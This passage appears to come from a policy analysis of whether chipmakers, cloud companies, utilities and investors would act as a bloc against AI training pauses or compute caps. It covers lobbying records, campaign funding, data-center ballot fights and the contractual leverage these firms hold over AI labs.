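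In 1986 the Alliance and DuPont supported international limits on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrialized countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman still told three senators that the evidence didn't justify drastic cuts. Later that month an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer had thinned over much of the world, and within two weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

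Historians disagree about why DuPont supported limits on CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the company expected to profit from more expensive substitutes, for which it was better prepared than many of its rivals. In their account, regulation created a market for the substitutes, because customers would otherwise have kept buying cheap CFCs.

Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives much more weight to the scientific assessments and the threat of regulation, and rejects the claim that DuPont had a substitute ready to sell. DuPont had largely stopped its research on substitutes around 1981, when the threat of new rules receded, and resumed it only in 1986. That timing fits Parson's account well, but it is also consistent with part of the other account, because once DuPont expected limits, it had good reason to prefer strict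 international rules that bound its competitors too.

CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so it could give them up without endangering the company. Nvidia, by comparison, gets 93% of its revenue from data centers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are closer to DuPont's position because they have large businesses that don't depend on frontier labs.

If a training pause applied to all labs and customers wanted enough inference, Nvidia could keep selling chips for inference, much as DuPont kept selling refrigerants by switching to a substitute. A compute cap would leave Nvidia without such a substitute. DuPont's preference for international rules also suggests that suppliers would resist a limit less if it applied to their foreign competitors.

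### How much of US growth comes from AI

Structural power depends on how much a government thinks the economy needs the investment. In late 2025, the consulting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics found that US private fixed investment was rising only because of AI, and Deutsche Bank's analysts thought the country would have been close to a recession without technology spending, according to Fortune (2025). The investor news site Longport put the expected capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta for that year at $344 billion, or 1.1% of GDP. The four companies plan to spend more than twice as much in 2026.

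The US economy grew at an annual rate of 2% in the first quarter of 2026. Investment in computers and other information equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of that, according to Bove (2026), in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*. Consumer spending, which is more than two-thirds of the economy, contributed only 1.08 points. (Other parts of the economy shrank, so the contributions of the growing parts add up to more than 2.)

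The 1.52 points overstate AI's contribution because they include all business software and research, much of it unrelated to AI. They also count imported equipment, which GDP leaves out. If a US company buys $100 billion of servers made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 billion, and US GDP doesn't change. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* calls how much of the AI boom consists of imports "an open and important question".

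Growth also depends on how much investment changes from year to year. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model that puts AI-related capital spending at about $765 billion in 2026. If companies spent the same amount in 2027, AI investment would add nothing to growth that year, although chipmakers and builders would be as busy as before. Slower expansion can therefore make growth figures look alarming even when nobody loses a job.

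If the $765 billion fell by a quarter, or about $190 billion, the direct effect would be at most 0.6% of a GDP of about $31 trillion, or around 0.3% if half the spending went on imports. Workers, power and building materials now used for AI could also move to other uses, as *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026) points out. But the move could take time, and a chip factory can't easily switch to making something else.

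### Shares and household wealth

Many more people have a stake in AI through the stock market. In October 2025, JPMorgan counted 30 AI-linked companies that made up about 44% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. If those shares halved and the others stayed level, the index would fall by about 22%, and a saver with $100,000 in a fund that tracks it would lose about $22,000.

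People spend only slightly less when their shares fall. The economist Josh Bivens uses a standard estimate that spending drops by about two cents for each dollar of lost stock market wealth, so the saver would spend about $440 less a year. At that rate, a $10 trillion fall in the value of shares would reduce consumption by around $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. Bivens considers this a heavy drag on growth but probably not enough to push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. Lost housing wealth reduces spending two or three times as much per dollar. Wang and Chen also find that households haven't borrowed on a broad scale to join the AI boom, the way they did to buy houses before 2008.

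In 2022, about 58% of American families owned some shares, mostly through retirement accounts, according to the Federal Reserve. But the richest tenth of households own nearly 90% of all shares by value. A fall in AI shares would therefore affect most families, but most of them would lose little. Wealthy donors and people close to retirement would feel it most, and politicians have reason to listen to both.

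A sharp reversal could thus lower GDP by about 1% through reduced investment and consumption, not counting any trouble at banks or credit funds. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* reports that the research firm Capital Economics reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. It considers a recession unlikely as long as demand for AI services stays firm, partly because data center projects take years and technology companies have hired few people. It expects Taiwan and Korea, which make much of the equipment, to suffer more.

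The Bank of England has warned that financial links make the worst case harder to estimate. SiliconANGLE concludes that Nvidia's financing plans have not yet made the AI buildout too big to fail but may be making it "too interconnected to fail quietly". A government that can't tell how far losses would spread may avoid a compute cap even if the most likely damage is moderate.

### What officials have said

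David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, made the economic argument in November 2025. He cited a press report that AI-related investment had accounted for nearly half of US growth in the first half of the year, and warned that a reversal would risk a recession. "We can't afford to go backwards," he wrote. Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* (2025) reports that he denied the next day that this was an argument for a bailout. (The article wrongly gives the figure as nearly half of GDP itself.)

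Sacks went further in May 2026, two months after leaving his post, writing that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". His evidence was that AI had supplied 75% of growth in the first quarter. But without AI's contribution of 1.52 percentage points, and with nothing replacing it, the economy would still have grown by about 0.5%. Sacks also treats progress in AI and investment in AI as the same thing, but capability pacing could slow progress without necessarily reducing investment.

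He had made a similar case in office. Bove recounts a meeting with technology leaders and lawmakers at which Sacks attacked efforts to slow AI for "all the damage that would do to our economic growth". An official influenced by structural power would talk this way, but Sacks is also a venture capitalist who favored light regulation for other reasons. At Davos in January 2026, he argued that too many state laws could cause the United States to "lose the AI race", according to Fortune (2026). We can't tell from his words alone whether the growth figures persuaded him or merely gave him another argument.

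Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been less alarmed. *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in October he dismissed the idea of "systemic" economic risks from the boom. Earlier that month he criticized AI "alarmism" but accepted that "safe" development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

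Bessent's confidence weakens Sacks's argument, because an economy that could withstand the collapse of an AI bubble could presumably withstand a gradual, deliberate slowdown. Some of Bessent's staff seem to be more worried than he is. Raw Story's *Trump continues pushing for AI despite report warning of its dire risks* (2026) describes a leaked Treasury report in which analysts saw a "significant risk" to the whole economic system. Such a warning could lead a government to protect AI investment whatever the consequences, or to limit the economy's dependence on that investment before the dependence grows.

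The administration also wants growth to help the public finances. Bessent told a G20 meeting that countries could escape their debts only by growing, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?* examines whether AI could provide that growth and tax revenue. A government that counts on AI for this has a reason to resist slower progress in capabilities as well as lower investment.

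### When voters don't want the investment

Lindblom's argument depends on voters wanting the jobs and growth that companies can withhold. Many Americans don't want data centers near their homes, so a company can't pressure them by threatening to build elsewhere. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on data center construction in December 2025, and Georgia's voters changed the majority on their utility commission in November 2026. Sacks thought prosperity would matter more to voters than their dislike of AI, and wrote: "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is."

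That may be true nationally, but the local economic benefits of a typical large data center decline substantially after construction because few people work there permanently, according to Brookings researchers whom Bove cites. Neighbors may still have to live with the noise and pay higher power bills. When a local official turns a project away, the town loses only a small share of the national growth it would have brought.

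The political scientist James Q. Wilson, whose work Colgan and colleagues build on, would have expected these neighbors to organize well. Wilson classified regulation by whether its costs and benefits fall on a few people or many. A halt to local construction concentrates its costs on the developer and its benefits on the neighbors, so both have reason to fight. A training pause would impose costs mainly on labs and suppliers, while its benefits, such as a lower risk of dangerous AI, would be spread over everyone. Wilson thought such policies usually need a determined organizer to represent the scattered beneficiaries.

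Hostility to data centers therefore weakens the suppliers' structural power most when a local or state government is considering a construction halt. It weakens that power much less when the proposal is a training pause or a compute cap, since a voter angry about power bills may have no opinion on how labs train their models. It could still have an indirect effect if national politicians came to see AI companies as unpopular and stopped worrying about offending them.

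### How to tell a bloc from firms acting alone

To tell a bloc from firms that merely have similar complaints, we need cases where acting together would lead a company to do something it wouldn't do for itself.

| Situation | What a bloc would do | What firms acting alone would do |
|---|---|---|
| A compute cap on all frontier labs | Take a joint position across chips, cloud, power and finance, and share the costs | Nvidia campaigns, while others stay quiet or ask for exemptions |
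| A construction halt | Owners of finished data centers join the opposition although their rents would rise | Those owners stay neutral or support the halt |
| A training pause by one lab | Backers of rival labs object | Backers of rival labs compete for its customers and chips |
| Capability pacing by all labs | Oppose it together as a step toward a cap | Mostly ignore it unless orders fall |
| An exemption for one company | The company refuses and keeps opposing the measure | The company accepts and drops its opposition |
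| A supplier that endorses a limit | Others put pressure on it, for example by withholding business | Others leave it alone or try to win its customers |

The rows on exemptions and construction halts provide the strongest tests, because a company would have to give up money to support the other companies. Joint statements are weaker evidence because they take little effort, and an industry association may issue one that some of its members don't care about. Silence is ambiguous, since Olson's theory predicts that small suppliers will let Nvidia pay even when they agree with it.

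A company can also resist strict rules by supporting mild ones. Colgan and colleagues mention that Exxon backed a modest carbon tax to prevent more costly rules. A supplier that praised capability pacing might likewise be trying to prevent a compute cap, so its position on the cap would be better evidence of its intentions than its praise for pacing.

If officials drop a proposal because they fear a recession, before any supplier has acted, that is evidence that suppliers have structural power but not that they form a bloc. The clearest sign of a bloc would be joint opposition to a compute cap, because a cap would hurt every group of suppliers. If suppliers failed to unite against a serious proposal for a cap, they would be unlikely to unite against a construction halt or capability pacing.

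## Lobbying, elections and legislation: where suppliers have acted together and apart

Suppliers had been lobbying Washington for years before Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Their record shows which issues they thought worth lobbying on and how often they took the same side. US law requires a company that lobbies the federal government to report every quarter roughly how much it spent and which issues and bills it raised. It doesn't have to disclose how much it spent on each issue or whether it supported or opposed a bill.

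### What suppliers spent

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Slightly more than in 2025 | $17.9 million | $8.7 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | About $14.8 million | $13.1–16.6 million | $6.4–9.4 million |
| Microsoft | About $10.3 million | $9.4–10.1 million | $5.1–5.6 million |
| Nvidia | $0.6 million | $5.0 million | $2.5 million |

The ranges come from two ways of counting. The lower figures for 2025 are Bloomberg's, as reported in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and the lower figures for 2026 are from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. The higher figures, and the 2024 figures for Alphabet and Microsoft, are from the watchdog group Issue One, as reported in Raw Story, Tech Oversight's *653 million in campaign contributions armies of lobbyists* and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More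 Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One probably counts more of each company's subsidiaries.

Totals for AMD and Oracle are harder to put together. AMD spent $2.6 million in the second and third quarters of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), slightly more than Nvidia spent in the same six months. AMD evidently did not leave the lobbying to Nvidia, as Olson's theory might predict a much smaller company would. Oracle spent more than $2 million in the last quarter of 2025.

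Nvidia's lobbying budget grew nearly eightfold between 2024 and 2025 and then leveled off. More recent growth has come largely from the labs. Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, compared with Nvidia's $1.25 million. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 22% more than in the second, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

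These are small sums for such companies. At the rate of the October 2026 quarter, Nvidia's operating income would cover its 2025 lobbying bill in about eight minutes. A lack of money therefore didn't limit its lobbying, and low spending doesn't mean that a company cared little.

The totals also leave out much of a company's influence. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about selling more chips to China. The $10 million figure is uncertain because Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not trace $3.7 million of it in the disclosures. Huang and Oracle's Larry Ellison also sit on a White House advisory council, where they can make their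 case to the president without hiring a lobbyist.

Nvidia's access became clearer in November 2026, when its board reinstated Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after he had resigned over reports about his personal conduct. President Trump claimed credit, but according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), the board cited government input only for its view that Huang's return posed no national security risk. It is unclear whether the White House brought about the decision or merely raised no objection. Huang disputes the suspicion, behind some of the reports, that a person he had a relationship with was a Chinese asset.

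### What they lobbied about

The next table sorts the issues that four suppliers listed in recent reports.

| Company and quarter | Rules for AI models | Chip exports | Energy and permits | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, first quarter of 2026 | AI in general, no bill | Chip Security, AI OVERWATCH and Remote Access Security Acts | AI and energy, no bill | None listed |
| AMD, first quarter of 2026 | AI policy in general | Chip Security, AI OVERWATCH and GAIN AI Acts | None listed | None listed |
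| Oracle, second quarter of 2026 | AI policy in general, executive orders on AI | All four of these acts | Permits and power for data centers, Ratepayer Protection Act | None listed |
| Microsoft, second quarter of 2026 | "AI Legislation", bills on AI fraud and digital replicas | US–China trade in general | Grid reliability, clean energy | Corporate and international taxes |

All four export bills would make it harder to supply China and other rivals with computing power. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify an exported chip's location. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block certain sales. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreign customers who rent chips over the internet. The GAIN AI Act would give American customers first claim on advanced chips.

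Nvidia (2026) listed only these export bills and the annual defense bill. Under energy, competition, computing and defense, its lobbyists wrote "artificial intelligence" and noted that no specific bill was involved. AMD's *Lobbying Report* (2026) also focuses on the right to sell abroad. Neither chipmaker listed a bill on AI safety, although POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in this Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms.

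Oracle's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers the concerns of both chipmakers and data center builders. It lists the export bills, because Oracle rents chips to customers abroad, as well as federal permits for data centers and the power to run them. Amazon lobbied on data centers, grid modernization and energy production in late 2025. Google mentioned data centers only once that quarter, in reference to foreign ones, though it also lobbied on the grid.

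Microsoft's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers issues as unrelated to AI as funding for high-speed rail in the Pacific Northwest, so its total can't be read as spending on AI. It lists two tax measures that Amazon also listed in the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), the 2025 tax law and a bill to stop the United States and Taiwan from taxing the same income twice. The 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year, which is worth a lot to companies buying billions of dollars' worth of chips. But large companies in most industries lobby for lower taxes, and they would do so whether or not AI slowed down.

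The near-absence of safety bills could mean that suppliers don't mind safety rules, or only that they saw no threat from them. Congress had not meaningfully regulated AI by early 2026, which Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) criticizes. The reports in the table also predate Amodei's September essay, the White House accord and the bill that senators blocked on September 29.

### Who took which side

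Public statements and press reports fill in some of the positions that the disclosures omit.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Suppliers in favor | Suppliers against | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal preemption | Stops states from enforcing their own AI laws | Nvidia, and reportedly Amazon, Google and Microsoft | None known | Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz in favor, Anthropic against a ten-year ban |
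| GAIN AI Act | Gives American customers first claim on advanced chips | Microsoft, and reportedly Amazon | Nvidia | Anthropic in favor, the White House against |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to verify where exported chips are | None known | Nvidia | AMD and Oracle lobbied on it without disclosing a position |
| California's SB 53 | Makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | None known | Some through trade groups | Anthropic in favor |

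More suppliers acted together on federal preemption of state AI laws than on any other issue. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to ban state AI laws for ten years. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. On December 3, 2025, Huang urged Congress not to let states regulate AI, according to *Jensen Huang*, a critical profile by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group. Later that month Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

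Despite their access, the companies needed the president because they couldn't win in Congress. Preemption is also an easy test of whether suppliers will act as a bloc, because none of them had to give up anything to support it. A single national set of rules would save the cloud companies money on their own models and might help Nvidia's customers grow.

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. Anthropic endorsed it, while the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, trade groups whose members include several suppliers, lobbied against it. The law requires nothing of a company that only makes chips, leases buildings or sells electricity. It affects Google because Google develops frontier models, so Google has a reason to oppose such laws that is unrelated to its role as a supplier.

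Companies that share a lobbyist don't necessarily share a position. Issue One counted 31 outside lobbyists who worked for at least two of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. But Microsoft and Nvidia were on opposite sides of the GAIN AI Act, and Anthropic disagreed with OpenAI and Meta about preemption.

### Why Microsoft and Nvidia split over the GAIN AI Act

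The GAIN AI Act would require chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD to offer their most powerful chips to American customers before selling them in China and other countries under an arms embargo. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft had publicly backed the bill and that officials of Amazon's cloud arm had privately told Senate staff that they supported it too.

The evidence is stronger for Microsoft, which took its position openly, than for Amazon, where it rests on what unnamed people told reporters. The disclosures don't settle the question. Microsoft's report for the second quarter of 2026 doesn't mention the bill, but the main fight over it had taken place half a year earlier.

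The two companies had a good commercial reason to support the act. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips. American cloud companies would buy all of them at $30,000 each, and Chinese companies would buy 20 at $35,000 each. If Nvidia can choose, it sells 20 in China and 80 at home, for $3.1 million. Under the act, it would have to sell all 100 at home, for $3.0 million. Nvidia would lose about 3% of its revenue, while the American companies would get a quarter more chips. Nvidia would also lose a group of bidders who keep prices up, and Chinese cloud companies would be less able to compete with Microsoft and Amazon.

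Nvidia denied that its foreign sales left American customers short of chips. The chips it was allowed to sell in China were mostly older or weaker models that American labs wanted less, although making them can use some of the same scarce factory capacity and memory. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* estimates that export restrictions had cost Nvidia $50 billion in sales, so the company had far more to lose than the 3% in the example.

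The White House asked members of Congress to oppose the chip export bill, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stocktwits' *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC*. In December 2025 lawmakers left it out of the annual defense bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called the omission a "massive lobbying win" for Nvidia. The same month, Trump eased the limits on chip sales to China for the second time that year.

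It is unclear how much of this was due to Nvidia's lobbying, because Sacks and others in the White House already believed that selling American chips abroad would keep foreign developers dependent on those chips. Nvidia's influence also has limits, since the government tightened export controls again late in 2026. The tighter controls helped create the surplus that drove down chip rents.

That surplus has changed the commercial reasons for the split. A cloud company gains from keeping chips in the country when they are scarce, but if rents are falling and it already owns hundreds of thousands of chips, it would prefer some of the new ones to go abroad. Microsoft and Amazon might therefore be less keen on a GAIN AI Act in 2027 than they were in 2025. A compute cap would also reduce their interest by making chips less scarce at home.

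### Who paid for the AI campaigns of 2026

Companies can't give money directly to candidates for Congress, but they can give unlimited amounts to a super PAC, a committee that campaigns for or against candidates without coordinating with them. Federal contractors generally can't give to super PACs, and Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle all sell to the federal government. Their executives can still donate as individuals. The table shows the known funding for the main AI committees up to February 2026, nine months before the election.

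| Committee | What it wants | Main donors | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One light national AI law instead of state laws | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife | $125 million raised in 2025 |
| Meta's committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project | State officials friendly to AI | Meta | $65 million |
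| Public First Action and its allied super PACs | More safeguards for AI | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic |

The first two amounts add up to the $190 million that Tech Oversight gives for the industry's super PACs. The main donors are an investor, a lab's president, a rival AI developer and another lab. None is a chipmaker, a cloud company that supplies frontier labs, a utility or a lender. Meta also spends more on federal lobbying than any of the suppliers, with $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). It buys enormous numbers of chips, but mainly for its own use.

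Suppliers have indirect ties to both sides. Microsoft and Nvidia own shares in OpenAI, although the Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's. Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of Anthropic, which paid for the campaign for more safeguards. If the two companies had seen regulation as a threat to their investment, they would have had reason to object to that donation, but they lacked the voting control to stop it.

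Early results were mixed. In the Illinois Democratic primaries of March 2026, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. The same month in North Carolina, a super PAC allied with Public First Action helped Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly held off a challenger. AI was one issue among many in these races, and a victory doesn't show that the money decided the outcome.

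Suppliers seem to have preferred to spend on access to people already in office. Alphabet and Microsoft were among the companies that pledged money for Trump's new White House ballroom. Nvidia has also been setting up its own political action committee (PAC), according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC*, and has told employees that decisions in Congress could have substantial consequences for the industry. An ordinary PAC like this one collects donations from employees and can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election, so it is better suited to getting meetings than to winning elections.

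### Data centers: united on building, divided on the bill

Suppliers' interests coincide most on construction. *Utility and AI interests are spending millions lobbying Congress, Trump* (Larreal, Dayak and Lozada, 2026) reports that cloud companies, utilities, equipment makers and their trade groups mentioned data centers in their lobbying disclosures for the last quarter of 2025.

Amazon spent more than $4 million on lobbying, and the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, spent $2.33 million. Exelon spent $460,000 and AEP $360,000. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google and Microsoft, spent more than $500,000. Nebius hired a firm to lobby the White House on data center policy. Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and Ecolab, which sells cooling and water services, spent several hundred thousand dollars each. All these totals include lobbying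 on other subjects.

Construction companies and many building trades unions are natural allies of the industry, because a large data center campus can employ thousands of electricians, pipefitters and laborers for years. They can bring in local voters who want the project, which the industry's lobbyists can't do. They have no particular stake in frontier AI, though, and would be just as happy to build a factory or a power plant.

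The alliance weakens over who should pay. A spokesperson for the Edison Electric Institute told Larreal and colleagues that it supports "responsible data center development" and wants to "protect everyday Americans from cost shifts". Utilities have asked data centers to accept long contracts and high minimum payments. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Data Center Coalition opposed the terms AEP wanted in Ohio's 2025 data center tariff and proposed looser ones, but the state sided with AEP.

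Power producers and utilities have also fought each other. In 2024 Amazon planned to take more electricity directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, next to a data center it was building. AEP and Exelon objected that Amazon would use the grid without paying its share, and that other customers could pay as much as $140 million a year as a result. Federal regulators rejected the arrangement that November. Amazon and Talen, the plant's owner, later changed the deal so that the power would pass through the grid.

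By 2026, rising electricity bills had made this a national issue. In January the Trump administration announced a bipartisan agreement that directed PJM to make data centers cover their own energy costs. In March, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge to pay for the power their data centers need. Although these companies compete with one another, they made this concession together, hoping to keep permission to build.

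### Why the industry lost the ballot measures

The pledge did not win over many local voters. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 data center ballot measures, most of which would restrict construction in some way, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

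Opponents of data centers talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. A finished data center also offers a town few jobs. Opposition had already blocked projects worth tens of billions of dollars in 2025, according to the research group Data Center Watch, which Larreal and colleagues cite.

The industry's influence in Washington was also of little use in local disputes. A chief executive's access to the president can't get a zoning change past several thousand angry residents. Few suppliers had a reason to help the developer, either. If a town rejects a developer's campus, that developer loses its land deal and its permits, but Nvidia can sell the same chips to a project in another state, and a rival developer may pick up the tenant.

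The score overstates how unpopular data centers are nationally, because opponents are most likely to organize a vote where they expect to win. It is also weak evidence about a training pause or a compute cap, since neither was on any of these ballots. But dozens of local restrictions could add up to a partial construction halt, and the suppliers were unable to prevent them even though this was the issue on which they were most united.

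### Where they behaved like a bloc

Suppliers came closest to acting as a bloc on preemption and faster permits, where companies from different parts of the supply chain asked for the same thing, often through shared trade groups. They opposed one another on chip exports and electricity costs, because in each case what helped one supplier hurt another. Microsoft even endorsed a legal limit on sales by Nvidia, its main chip supplier, and Nvidia kept selling to Microsoft.

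No supplier clearly gave up its own money in these disputes to protect the others. As with preemption, nearly all of them would want the same outcome on a compute cap for frontier labs, so they could still oppose one together despite their quarrels over exports and power bills. Those quarrels do suggest that a government might divide them by promising the cloud companies first claim on whatever chips the cap allowed, or by letting Nvidia sell more chips abroad.

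## What pressure suppliers and investors can put on a lab

A lab can slow down voluntarily without a new law, so suppliers and investors can't stop it by lobbying Congress. They would have to press the lab directly, through their shares, loans and contracts. Anthropic published many of these terms for its November 2026 listing, but some possible forms of pressure are only inferred from how the business works.

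| Channel | Evidence that the power exists | What could trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and consent rights | Documents show that suppliers have almost no votes at Anthropic | A change to the company's structure |
| Withheld or conditional funding | Documented, but the exact targets are secret | Missed revenue targets or late capacity |
| Payment for unused capacity | Documented | Spending less than the contracted minimum |
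| Lower priority for future chips | Inferred | Smaller orders while chips are scarce |
| Transfer of capacity to a rival | Documented for SpaceX | 90 days' notice |
| Lower valuation | Inferred | Investors expecting less revenue |

### Shares without votes

Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the listing. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), these shares, like Amazon's, have no ordinary voting rights but carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares.

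Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects four of the company's seven directors and whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they decide the other three seats. Suppliers' shares generally gain votes if sold to an unrelated buyer, but that buyer still couldn't outvote the founders. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders' stock was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

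Outside investors had more formal influence before the listing. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), holders of voting preferred shares elected one director. Under an earlier charter, matters listed in a confidential agreement needed approval from either that director or 61% of the board.

The new structure protects Anthropic's leaders from suppliers, but it doesn't ensure that they will put safety first. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Shareholders would also find it hard to win a lawsuit over profits lost to a slowdown. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose. The law also generally protects directors who make an informed decision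 in which they have no personal interest.

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation appoints and can remove the operating company's directors. Microsoft owns about as much of the company as the foundation does but has no such power. OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general that, on safety and security questions, the directors would consider only its mission and not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation can also stop a model's release.

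OpenAI could not restructure without Microsoft's consent. The negotiations took much of 2025, and Microsoft received a large stake in OpenAI and a $250 billion Azure contract. OpenAI would not have needed Microsoft's consent to pause training.

### Money that comes with conditions

Investors don't need votes to influence a lab that is counting on their next payment. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI met the deadline. SoftBank's terms concerned corporate structure, but an investor could in principle set similar terms for revenue or model releases.

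Some of Anthropic's funding depends on revenue and computing capacity. Google has up to $10 billion left to provide, and Zinner reports that it can defer funding tied to Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Amazon offers another $15 billion in three steps as Anthropic meets capacity milestones. AMD has up to $2.5 billion left to provide, which depends on the delivery and deployment of its chips.

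A training pause wouldn't by itself cause Anthropic to miss these milestones if it kept accepting new capacity. Anthropic has blacked out the revenue targets, according to Rijo, so outsiders can't tell how far sales would have to fall before Google could withhold its money. Even if all three companies withheld all their remaining money, Anthropic would lose access to $27.5 billion, less than a quarter of the roughly $117 billion it kept from the listing and private sale.

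Broadcom's financing could even make a slowdown easier for a while, because Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic instead of cash for the rent on its chips. The notes carry 9% interest if issued in normal conditions and 13% if issued during a "Breach Period". At first, Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter rather than collecting it in cash. After three years, $10 billion of notes would grow to about $13.1 billion at 9% or $14.7 billion at 13%.

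### The bill for unused capacity

Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are the best-documented source of pressure. Zinner reports that Anthropic can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the problem. Anthropic would still owe the payments if it decided that a model was too dangerous to train.

These contracts prevent a lab from saving money on compute when it slows down, though they don't charge it extra for doing so. Suppose a lab has revenue of 100 and spends 60 on compute and 30 on everything else, for a profit of 10. It pauses training, and its revenue falls to 80 because some customers switch to a rival with better models. If it could cut its compute bill to 40, it would still make 10, but if its contracts kept the bill at 60, it would lose 10.

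Kahn reports that Anthropic tells investors it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. The pressure therefore comes more from this need to grow than from any threat by a supplier. It would build slowly, because the largest payments come in the late 2020s.

Anthropic may be able to avoid some of its commitments. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of them either depend on conditions that haven't yet been met, such as a supplier finding financing, or can be terminated. Only about $4.3 billion of that falls due by September 2027.

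### Losing chips to a rival

No published document gives Nvidia or Google the right to move a lab down the waiting list because it has paused training. They may not need that right, because a chipmaker with more orders than chips can decline the lab's next order. A lab could also lose its place without any supplier wanting to punish it. Nvidia reserves parts years ahead, so if a lab skipped two years of orders, other customers might already have claimed the next generation of chips. Anthropic reduces this risk by using chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD.

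Some suppliers could also take back capacity that a lab already uses. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX have grown to as much as $120.5 billion, and payments under them were due to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December. That is nearly as much as Anthropic spent each month on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. The 90-day exit right applies only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, so SpaceX could take back all of the capacity by the end of May.

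SpaceX could then use the chips to train its own Grok models, perhaps while Anthropic was pausing. It wouldn't have to give a reason, so we might never know whether the pause had led to the decision.

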